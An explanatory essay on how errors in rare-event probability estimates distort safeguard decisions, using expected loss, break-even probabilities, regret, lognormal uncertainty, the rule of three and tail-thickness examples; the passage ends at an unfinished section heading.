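# How errors in estimates of rare events lead to catastrophic decisions

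## What a tail probability is and how it enters a decision

A tail probability is the probability of an outcome far from the usual ones, such as a loss above a high threshold. The name comes from the curve of a probability distribution, where most of the probability sits in a hump around the ordinary outcomes and a thin tail runs out toward the extreme ones. *A Small Chance of Disaster* (Broome, 2013) gives an example from climate science. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the concentration of greenhouse gas doubled. The distributions from different research groups tended to peak between one and three degrees Celsius, but more than half of them put the probability of a figure higher than 6.7 degrees above 5%. This tail probability is fairly large. Decisions about industrial accidents or asteroid impacts can depend on probabilities thousands of times smaller,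 and estimates of these are often wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Expected loss

A house will probably not burn down this year, and its owner may still be right to buy a fire extinguisher. Broome uses this case to show why the most likely outcome can be a poor guide to a choice. A very bad outcome may outweigh the likely ones even after one discounts it for its small probability. The usual way to do the discounting is to work out the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses. For losses d₁ to dₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

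expected loss = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

If the probabilities are per year and the losses are in dollars, the answer comes out in dollars per year.

About 5% of insured American homeowners file a claim each year, and the average payout for property damage from 2018 to 2022 was $15,747, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024). Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of roughly $790 per household per year. Most households lose nothing in a given year and a few lose far more than $790 (fire and lightning claims averaged $83,991), but an insurer with 100,000 such customers can expect to pay out about $79 million a year, and the actual total will usually be close to that.

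TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, points out that an expected loss does not show whether it comes from many small losses or from a few large and improbable ones. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the formula "risk is probability times consequence" for the same reason. They defined risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and drew it as a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Tail probabilities are the heights of this curve at its far right end.

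### A $1 million safeguard against a $100 billion disaster

Suppose an organisation can pay $1 million a year for a safeguard that would prevent a $100 billion disaster. For simplicity, assume the safeguard works perfectly. The organisation's best estimate of the disaster's probability is 1 in a million per year. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is one millionth of $100 billion, or $100,000 a year. The safeguard costs ten times the loss it is expected to prevent, so on these figures the organisation should decline it.

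Now suppose that the true probability is 1 in 100,000, one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) higher, and that everything else stays the same. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, exactly the price of the safeguard, so there is no longer a case for declining it. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and declining is a serious mistake.

An expected loss of $100,000 a year could come from a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $1 million, or from a 1 in a million chance of losing $100 billion. Kaplan and Garrick objected that multiplying probability by loss treats such different risks as the same. An organisation could pay for the smaller loss out of its ordinary budget, and within a few decades its accounts would show whether 1 in 10 was about right. The larger loss would ruin almost any organisation, which would have no such record to check the estimate against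 beforehand.

### Everyday anchors for very small probabilities

Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the probabilities of serious accidents at chemical plants, along with comparisons such as deaths in car accidents. They concluded that people need fairly rich context of this sort before they can use the numbers.

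Mortality statistics provide examples of small probabilities. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* lists lifetime odds of death in the United States, based on 2024 data: 1 in 101 for a motor-vehicle crash, 1 in 1,365 for fire or smoke and 1 in 14,115 for a cataclysmic storm. According to its *Odds of Dying* page, the Council calculates lifetime odds by dividing one-year odds by a life expectancy of 79 years. Multiplying by 79 gives yearly odds of about 1 in 8,000 for the crash, 1 in 108,000 for the fire and 1 in 1.1 million for the storm. The crash figure is close to the rate of 12.1 traffic deaths per 100,000 people in the CDC's *Accidents or Unintentional Injuries*. The National Weather Service puts the yearly chance of being struck by lightning, though not necessarily killed, at 1 in 1,222,000.

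A probability of 1 in 100,000 is roughly an average American's chance of dying in a fire this year, and 1 in a million is roughly the chance of being struck by lightning. These are population averages, and the Council warns that they may not fit a particular person, whose odds depend on where they live and what they do. The Council also leaves out any cause with fewer than 20 deaths, because odds based on so few deaths vary too much from year to year. Lightning was below that threshold in 2024, so a full year of data from a country of 340 million people was not enough to give stable odds.

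### Chance and uncertainty about a chance

The odds of dying in a fire come from counts of actual deaths, but the 1 in a million in the safeguard decision is not based on such counts, since the disaster has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, which is a fact about the world, and "probability" for a numerical measure of somebody's state of knowledge. They illustrated the dependence on knowledge with a case from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said that reaching into the mailbox wasn't risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

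Kaplan and Garrick proposed a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 to give the second kind of number a definite meaning. A probability of 0.632 is the degree of confidence that someone drawing blindfolded has that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. A larger basket extends the scale to rare events. If someone gives the disaster a probability of 1 in a million this year, they are as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of a million. If that estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the correct comparison is a basket with ten marked coupons.

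The risk literature draws the same distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains it with a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. An analyst who knows the exact rate of false alarms still cannot tell whether one will occur today, because that depends on chance. If the analyst does not know the rate, the uncertainty is also epistemic. Testing the detector may reduce this epistemic uncertainty, but it may also increase it, because research sometimes uncovers sources of uncertainty that nobody had recognised.

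Whether an uncertainty counts as chance or as missing knowledge depends on the question. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture on reactor risk analysis, gives the example of a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on the local condition of the metal. That condition is a matter of chance if the question is about a weld picked at random, but for one particular weld it is a fact that an inspector could in principle find out.

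When somebody knows the chance of an event and nothing else that bears on it, their confidence should equal that chance, a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* records. When the chance is itself uncertain, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture averages over the possible chances, weighting each by how plausible it is. Suppose the organisation is 90% sure that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in a million and thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1 in 100,000. The overall probability is

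0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.0000019,

or 1.9 in a million. The expected loss rises from $100,000 to $190,000 a year, and more than half of it now comes from the possibility that the organisation thinks unlikely.

Bad luck in one year doesn't change the chance of bad luck in the next, but a wrong estimate of that chance stays wrong every year, and at every site where the organisation uses it, until somebody corrects it.

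### Why a tenfold error is easy to miss

Experience corrects estimates of common events fairly quickly. If one analyst puts the yearly probability of a flood at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100, fifty years without a flood would have a probability of about 0.5% on the first estimate and about 61% on the second, so such a record would strongly favor the second. If the estimates are instead 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the probabilities are 99.95% and 99.995%, and fifty years without a flood give almost no reason to prefer either. People tend to infer more from such records than they support. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) observes that people may assume a risk is lower than it is after a few calm years, and higher than it is after a bad year.

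Calibration, the ordinary test of a forecaster, fails for the same reason. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the events given a 1% probability happen. UBC's *Calibration*, a university course page, describes taking all the days on which the forecast gave a 90% chance of rain and counting the fraction on which it rained. This works because forecasters issue many forecasts and rain is common. If someone gave a probability of 1 in a million to each of a million separate events, about one would be expected to happen if the estimates were right and about ten if they were all ten times too low, and that difference would show. But an organisation that makes one such estimate a year will never collect enough cases to detect the error. Standard displays are also too coarse. The charts in *Probability Verification*, from the US weather agency NOAA, sort forecasts into bins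 10 percentage points wide, so 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million fall into the same bin as 5%.

People also judge small probabilities poorly by intuition. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asked Harvard law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told the risk was 1 in 100,000, others 1 in a million. With a plain description of the risk, the average answers were $241 and $59, about a fourfold difference for a tenfold difference in risk. With a gruesome description of the cancer, they were $250 and $212. Students who read the gruesome version therefore offered about $25 million per expected cancer avoided at the higher risk and about $212 million at the lower. The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, so the exact amounts deserve little weight. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also describe an earlier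 experiment by Sandman and colleagues, in which people responded to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 just as they did to one of 1 in a million.

Insensitivity to the number can lead to too little protection as well as too much. Berger and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid striking the Earth, for which they cite a yearly probability between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million. They suggest that people see a figure close to zero and never multiply it by the size of the loss. People thus tend to spend too much on vivid disasters and too little on unfamiliar ones, and in both cases the response depends little on whether the estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

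Specialists also make mistakes with small probabilities. When Berger and colleagues, who include Zeckhauser himself, retell the arsenic experiment in their published chapter, they describe a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as "10 times as great" as one of 1 in 100,000, when it is one-tenth as great. If they had confused 1 in 10 with 1 in 100, somebody would very likely have noticed.

### Where errors enter

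Errors can enter the safeguard decision through the data, the model, people's judgement, the estimated loss and the rule for acting. Data on rare events are scarce. Berger and colleagues note that a century of records is too short to establish the frequency of a hurricane that comes about once in 50 years. The model that turns data into a probability may be wrong, as estimates of the Space Shuttle's reliability were, or may omit a route to disaster, such as sabotage or a design error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture reports that when a model of how fast fire spreads along electrical cables was compared with experiments, its speeds had to be multiplied by about 15, with a plausible range from 4 to 57. People who estimate a probability by judgement can differ by as much or more. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that when researchers must extrapolate from mice on high doses to humans on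 low ones, one may put a risk at 1 in a million and another may put it 100 times higher. The $100 billion loss is also an estimate. For the worst disasters, such an estimate is partly a moral judgement, since, as Broome argues, nobody can say how bad human extinction would be without deciding whether it is bad that future people never come to exist. An organisation with sound estimates of the probability and the loss can still choose badly if it treats every very small probability as zero, or if it combines several cautious assumptions and acts on the result as though it were the best estimate.

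## Finding the probability at which the decision changes

To decide whether to buy a safeguard, an organisation only needs to know whether the probability of the disaster is above or below the point at which the safeguard pays for itself. For a $1 million safeguard against a $100 billion disaster, that point is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million and the truth is 1 in 10 million, the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but the organisation should decline the safeguard either way. If the estimate is 1 in 500,000 and the truth is 1 in 50,000, the estimate is wrong by the same factor, but it leads the organisation to decline a safeguard it should buy.

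### The break-even probability

Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguard, L the loss it would prevent, and p the yearly probability of that loss. Without the safeguard the expected loss is pL, and with it the organisation pays C. Buying is better if pL is greater than C, so the break-even probability, at which the safeguard is worth exactly what it costs, is

p* = C / L.

For the safeguard, $1 million divided by $100 billion gives 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

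Weather forecasters give their users the same rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* describes a precaution that costs one tenth of the loss it would prevent. A user should take it whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. The user can check after a season of forecasts whether the rule was valuable, but an organisation deciding about a 1 in 100,000 event can't check this way.

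Few safeguards work perfectly. If a safeguard removes a fraction r of the risk, it saves rpL a year, and the break-even probability rises to C / (rL). A safeguard that stops half of all disasters breaks even at 1 in 50,000.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this reasoning to the United States, where by their estimate yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by $75 billion in the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed that the extra money cut the risk by half. An attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing costs about $500 million, so the increase would break even only if, without any security measures, there would be

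$75 billion / (0.5 × $500 million) = 300

such attacks a year. For attacks like the 2005 London bombings, at $5 billion each, the figure is 30 a year, and for attacks as costly as September 11, at $200 billion, it is three every four years. Mueller and Stewart compared these figures with the record. In the twelve years after 2001, 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks in the United States came to light, and the attackers killed 19 Americans. They concluded that the increase was probably too large.

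The true rate is clearly below 300 bombings a year, even without a good estimate of it. The method is less conclusive when a larger loss lowers the break-even rate. In Mueller and Stewart's table, a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York causes a loss of $5 trillion, so the extra spending breaks even at about one such attack every 33 years. They think such an attack is very unlikely, but twelve years without one can't confirm this, because even at the break-even rate there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none in that time. They also found that the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if it removed 90% of the risk and an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. They accept that some readers will find that rate plausible and others will regard September 11 as an aberration.

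### What a wrong choice costs

Regret is how much worse, in expectation, a choice is than the best choice given the true probability. Suppose the true probability is k times the break-even probability, with k greater than 1. The expected loss is then kC, and the safeguard would have cost C, so an organisation that skips it has a regret of

kC − C = C(k − 1).

Now suppose the true probability is k times below break-even. The expected loss is only C/k, and an organisation that buys the safeguard anyway has a regret of

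C − C/k = C(1 − 1/k).

For the $1 million safeguard, the yearly regrets are:

| True probability differs from break-even by a factor of | Regret from skipping, if it is higher | Regret from buying, if it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| 100 | $99 million | $0.99 million |

An organisation that buys a needless safeguard wastes at most its price, but one that skips a necessary safeguard can lose many times that price in expectation. In both cases, the expected cost of the mistake is L multiplied by the difference between the true probability and the break-even probability. If break-even is 1 in 100,000, a true probability of 1 in 10,000 is 9 in 100,000 above it, while a true probability of 1 in a million is only 0.9 in 100,000 below it. Wrongly skipping the safeguard in the first case therefore costs ten times as much, in expectation,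 as wrongly buying it in the second.

Because of this asymmetry, the safeguard can be worth buying even when it is probably unnecessary. Suppose the organisation knows that the true probability is either ten times above break-even or ten times below it, and puts the chance of the higher value at q. The expected regret is $9 million × q for skipping the safeguard and $0.9 million × (1 − q) for buying it. Buying is better whenever q is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

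### When the precaution is dangerous

This argument for caution depends on the assumption that a safeguard can cost no more than its price. Some precautions also cause harm, and adding the expected harm, H, to the cost makes the break-even probability (C + H) / L. If the safeguard had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a different $100 billion disaster, H would be $10 million, and the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. Buying the safeguard when the true probability was 1 in a million would then result in a regret of $10.9 million a year, though the organisation would regard the purchase as cautious if its analyst had overlooked H.

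After the September 11 attacks, many Americans avoided flying. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) argued that some of these people drove instead and that many of them died as a result. He cites a calculation that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as one nonstop flight. By that figure, driving 300 miles is about 25 times as dangerous as flying the same distance nonstop, so driving would have been safer only if terrorism had made the flight more than about 25 times as dangerous as usual.

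Gigerenzer's first study, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered three months and concluded that more people had died because they avoided flying than passengers had died on the four hijacked flights. In the 2006 study, he examined the 18 months after the attacks and counted the extra deaths in the first twelve, from October 2001 to September 2002. His baseline for each month was the average number of fatal crashes in that month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine because crashes had already been running slightly above average in early 2001. Fatal crashes exceeded the baseline in all twelve months. The excess totaled 1,505 fatal crashes and 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passenger deaths on the hijacked flights. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips. Gigerenzer called the number an estimate because a study of this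 kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to the first study, argued that the study's design could not test the hypothesis. The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals did from totals for a whole population, and national totals cannot show that the people who died on the road would otherwise have flown. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reviews the later exchange. Su and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so the 2.9% rise that Gigerenzer reported for late 2001 was ordinary. They found a significant increase in road deaths in the Northeast but not nationally, and suggested that stress had made people in the Northeast drive worse. Gigerenzer and a colleague replied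 with data for each state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths had increased where driving had increased, and the increase did not depend on a state's distance from New York.

The state data make it likely that driving increased and that the increase caused deaths, but they don't show how much of the increase came from fear of flying. Inconvenience at airports may also have contributed, and it lasted longer than the fear. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that the delays and costs of new airport security caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading short-haul passengers to drive instead.

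The harm also depends on what people do instead. Gigerenzer notes that Spaniards took fewer trains after the 2004 Madrid bombings but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. Ayton and colleagues found that after the 2005 London bombings, Underground journeys were 7.1% lower than expected and cycling was 10.6% higher. Cycling in London had about 16 times as many deaths per trip as the Underground. In the second half of 2005 there were 214 more cycling casualties than expected, presumably mostly injuries, and no detectable increase in car casualties.

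### Error bars and the mean probability

Analysts often attach a range to an estimate, such as 1 in a million, give or take a factor of ten. It may seem that a wide range is itself a reason to buy the safeguard. For a single choice judged by expected loss it is not, because the expected loss depends only on the average of the possible probabilities:

expected loss = L × (mean of p).

Suppose one organisation is certain that the yearly probability is 1 in a million. Another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in a million. A third is 99% sure that the disaster is impossible but thinks there is a 1% chance that the probability is 1 in 10,000. In all three cases the mean is 1 in a million and the expected loss is $100,000 a year, so all three should decline. Under expected loss, the width of the range affects the decision only if it changes the mean, though someone who dislikes uncertainty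 for its own sake may want a different rule.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, showed that logical consistency requires this averaging for a single occurrence. He noted that some people had recommended the median instead, the value that the true number is equally likely to be above or below.

The range does matter when the same unknown probability applies in several places. Suppose the third organisation has two sites with the same yearly probability of disaster and that, given this probability, disasters occur independently across sites and years. The chance of a disaster at both sites in the same year is 1% of 1 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 billion. For the organisation that is certain the probability is 1 in a million, the chance is 1 in a trillion, which is 100 times smaller. After a disaster at one site, the third organisation would know that disasters are possible, and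 its estimate for the other site would jump from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Howard worked through a similar example with nuclear plants, in which the failure of one plant significantly raised the probability of failure at another.

Nuclear regulators use the mean in practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) proposed a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the reactor core, and intended operators to compare it with their mean estimates. Means are also convenient because an analyst can add the mean risks from fires, floods and earthquakes to get the mean risk for the whole plant, while the sum of the medians is generally not the median of the total.

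### A mean far above the median

For a rare event, the mean and the median can be very different. An analyst who says "1 in a million, give or take a factor of ten" usually treats 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 as equally likely errors. A lognormal distribution describes this belief. The logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, so errors by equal factors up and down are equally likely. In its documentation, ecoinvent, a database of the environmental effects of products, gives the formulas. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

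median = exp(μ), and mean = exp(μ + σ²/2).

The documentation describes the mean as slightly higher than the median, which is true when σ is small. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, σ is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303, and the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, or about 14 times. A median of 1 in a million then gives a mean of about 14 in a million. At that mean, the expected loss is $1.4 million a year, so the organisation should buy the safeguard that it would have declined based on the median.

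There is an 84% chance that the probability is below break-even, in which case the safeguard is not worth its price. The organisation should still buy it, because the other 16% of the distribution includes some very high probabilities. If the organisation used the median and declined, it would lose about $0.4 million a year in expectation.

The correction is very sensitive to the assumed spread:

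| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Mean probability, with a median of 1 in a million | Expected loss per year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | $0.1 million | decline |
| 0.5 | 1.9 in a million | $0.19 million | decline |
| 0.9 | 8.6 in a million | $0.86 million | decline |
| 1 | 14 in a million | $1.4 million | buy |
| 1.25 | 63 in a million | $6.3 million | buy |

The decision changes at a standard deviation of about 0.93 orders of magnitude, and hardly anyone knows their uncertainty that precisely. It can even depend on what the analyst meant by "give or take a factor of ten". If the analyst meant one standard deviation, the mean is 14 in a million and the organisation should buy. If the analyst meant a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth, the standard deviation is only about 0.6 orders of magnitude, the mean is 2.7 in a million, and the organisation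 should decline.

The mean also depends heavily on the upper end of the distribution. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, about half of the mean comes from the top 1% of the distribution, where the probability is higher than about 1 in 4,700. Few analysts have considered whether the chance of such high values is 1% or 0.1%, so that chance comes from the lognormal formula instead of their judgement. If the analyst has reason to think the probability cannot be higher than 1 in 4,700, and replaces every value above that with 1 in 4,700, the mean falls to 9.3 in a million and the organisation should decline again. Before relying on a mean calculated from a formula, it is therefore worth asking what would have to be true for the probability to be 1 in 1,000, and how plausible that is.

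### Which inputs could change the choice

One-way sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time, holds the others at their best estimates, and records whether the choice changes. Suppose the organisation considers the following ranges plausible, and starts from an estimate of exactly 1 in a million:

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Expected loss prevented per year | Value at which the choice changes |
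|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 to $10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss | $100 billion | $30 billion to $300 billion | $30,000 to $300,000 | $1 trillion |
| Share of risk removed | 100% | 50% to 100% | $50,000 to $100,000 | none |
| Yearly cost | $1 million | $0.5 million to $2 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The organisation should focus on estimating the probability more accurately, because it is the only input whose plausible range includes the value at which the choice changes. A more careful quotation for the safeguard's price would not change the decision.

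Varying one input at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. The safeguard prevents an expected $400,000 a year if only the probability rises, to 4 in a million, and $300,000 if only the loss rises, to $300 billion. Neither amount is enough to justify buying it. If both rise, it prevents $1.2 million, and the organisation should buy it. Mueller and Stewart's table avoids part of this problem by varying the size of the attack and the share of risk removed together.

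A decision needs less analysis when the estimated probability is further from break-even. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes that the operator of a nuclear plant wants to make to the terms of its licence. The regulator will consider a change that raises the yearly probability of core damage by less than 1 in a million, normally without a calculation of the plant's total risk. It will consider an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the operator can reasonably show that the total probability is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and it does not normally consider larger increases. Its review becomes more intensive as the result gets closer to one of these boundaries. When the result is far below them, a simple bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, may be enough. By the same reasoning, if pessimistic assumptions gave a 1 in 10 million chance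 of the $100 billion disaster, the organisation could decline the safeguard without further work. An estimate of 1 in a million would need more analysis, because it is only a factor of ten below break-even, which is within the usual error for events this rare.

### What better information is worth

The organisation could pay for a study before choosing. It should pay no more than the value of perfect information, which is the expected cost of choosing now minus the expected cost of choosing after learning the true probability.

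Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 50 in a million, so without further information the organisation should buy, at a cost of $1 million a year. If it could learn the true probability first, half the time it would learn that it was 1 in 10,000 and buy for $1 million. The other half of the time it would learn that it was 1 in a million, decline, and face an expected loss of $0.1 million. The average is

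0.5 × $1 million + 0.5 × $0.1 million = $0.55 million,

so perfect information is worth $0.45 million a year. This equals the expected regret of buying now, a 50% chance of $0.9 million. With the lognormal distribution above, whose standard deviation is one order of magnitude, perfect information is worth about $0.7 million a year, because the organisation would usually learn that it could save the price of the safeguard.

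Knowing the probability is worth less than knowing whether the disaster will happen, and Howard showed that it can never be worth more. Someone who could foresee the disaster would buy the safeguard only in the year they needed it and save almost the full $1 million in every other year.

Real studies are imperfect, and a study is worth nothing if no result could change the choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies this idea to medicine by setting two threshold probabilities for a disease. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease is between them, withhold treatment without testing when it is lower, and treat without testing when it is higher.

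The safeguard decision can demand a surprisingly accurate study. Suppose the probability is again equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, and a study identifies the correct value 90% of the time. If it points to 1 in a million, there is still a 10% chance that the truth is 1 in 10,000, and the mean is

0.9 × 1 in a million + 0.1 × 1 in 10,000 = 10.9 in a million.

This is just above break-even, so the organisation should buy the safeguard whatever the study finds, which makes the study worthless. If the study is right 95% of the time, the mean after a reassuring result falls to about 6 in a million. The organisation can then decline the safeguard, and the study is worth about $0.2 million a year.

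## Estimating a rare event from limited data

The only direct evidence about a disaster is often a record of years in which it did not happen. Such a record puts an upper limit on the disaster's probability, but for very rare events the limit is usually far too high to settle a decision. To get a lower figure, analysts extrapolate from smaller events or multiply the failure rates of separate parts, and both methods can be wrong by large factors.

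### What a clean record can show

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, because some series were very small.

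Supporting a claim of "1 in a million" takes about three million trials without a failure. If a trial is one site watched for one year, 3,000 similar sites would need a thousand years. Showing that the probability is below the safeguard's break-even point of 1 in 100,000 would still take 300,000 site-years without a failure. Even if the true probability is exactly 1 in a million, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure in three million trials. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the organisation would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

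The bound is also a poor estimate. Fifty years without a disaster give an upper bound of about 6% a year, and at that probability the expected loss from a $100 billion disaster would be $6 billion a year. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends the rule of three for assigning a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect that the trials never observed look more common than it is.

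Calculating expected loss requires the mean probability of failure, which can't be estimated from a record with no failures alone. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) combined the record with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the record. In their example, an old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead assumed a prior mean equal to the old agent's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. Updating this prior with the 167 patients lowered the mean to 0.022% and the 95% upper limit to 0.11%.

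Analysts who want to avoid judgement sometimes choose a "noninformative" prior, which is supposed to make the estimate depend on the data alone. Winkler and colleagues found that this does not work when the event never occurs in the data. A common choice, the uniform prior, treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It gave an upper limit of 1.8% for the contrast agent, while other priors of the same general kind gave limits arbitrarily close to zero. For the safeguard decision, a uniform prior and fifty years without a disaster would give a mean of 1 in 52 and an expected loss of $1.9 billion a year. If the organisation's prior was instead equivalent to observing one disaster in a million years, the same fifty years would move the mean only from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,050. Both results come almost entirely from the prior, so a reviewer should ask what supports it.

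Using the upper bound of a false-positive rate as a cautious estimate can understate the risk of disease. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so at that rate the chance that she had it was a little under 2%. With a prior based on expert advice, the mean false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000, and the chance that she had the disorder was 5.3%, about three times as high.

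### A misjudged spread

Even if a disaster has never happened, there may be plenty of data on smaller events. For example, an organisation might know the highest water level in each of the past fifty years and the level at which its site would flood. It could fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the yearly highs and use it to estimate the probability of a flood. The estimate depends mainly on how many standard deviations, or sigmas, the flood level is above the average.

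Suppose the flood level is five estimated standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a flood at least that high in a given year is about 1 in 3.5 million. If such a flood would cause a $100 billion loss, the expected loss is $29,000 a year, and the organisation should decline the $1 million safeguard. But if the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the estimate, the flood level is only 5/1.2 = 4.17 true standard deviations above the average. The probability is then about 1 in 65,000, which is 54 times higher, and the expected loss is $1.5 million a year, so the organisation should buy the safeguard.

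The organisation may have no reason to think its estimate of the spread is too low rather than too high. If the true spread is 20% smaller, the flood level is 6.25 sigmas away and the probability is about 1 in 5 billion. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is

0.5 × (1 in 65,000) + 0.5 × (1 in 5 billion) ≈ 1 in 129,000,

which is still 27 times the original figure. The errors do not cancel, because an overestimated spread can lower the probability by at most 1 in 3.5 million, while an underestimated spread can raise it by many times that amount. The expected loss is now about $0.77 million, just under the price of the safeguard. If the error could be 25% in either direction, it would be about $1.6 million.

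The effect grows quickly with distance from the average:

| Distance from the average, in estimated sigmas | Probability if the estimated spread is right | Multiplier if the true spread is 20% higher | Multiplier if it is equally likely to be 20% higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 54 | 27 |
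| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 290 | 145 |

Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, used the four-sigma case to argue that uncertainty about a model fattens its tails. A mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one has more probability far from the center than a single curve of average width. Taleb then pointed out that the 20% is also an estimate, so it has an error, and that error has an error of its own. If the error is 10% at each of five levels, a three-sigma event becomes 2.7 times as likely as in the simple calculation, and a five-sigma event becomes 146 times as likely.

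The size of this effect depends on whether the errors shrink from one level to the next. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019), a constant error at every level, however small, makes the variance (the square of the standard deviation) grow without limit as levels are added. If the error starts at 20% and each level's error is 90% of the one before, the variance rises by only 23%, although extreme values still become much more common. No data set can show the error at the tenth level, so the unlimited growth comes from an assumption. Taleb accepts that an analyst may stop at some level, if the analyst openly states this as an assumption. The table needs only one level, and an error of 20% there is ordinary. With 14 independent observations from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 20%, and with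 50 it is about 10%.

More data reduce this kind of error. In 1908 the statistician William Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out a distribution that accounts for the error in estimating the spread from a sample. With 50 observations, his method makes an event five estimated sigmas above the average about 16 times as likely as the simple calculation gives. With 1,000 observations, the event is only about 1.2 times as likely. Taleb objects that this covers only sampling error. The spread itself may change, so even a precise estimate from a thousand past observations may not hold in the future.

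### Fitting only the tail

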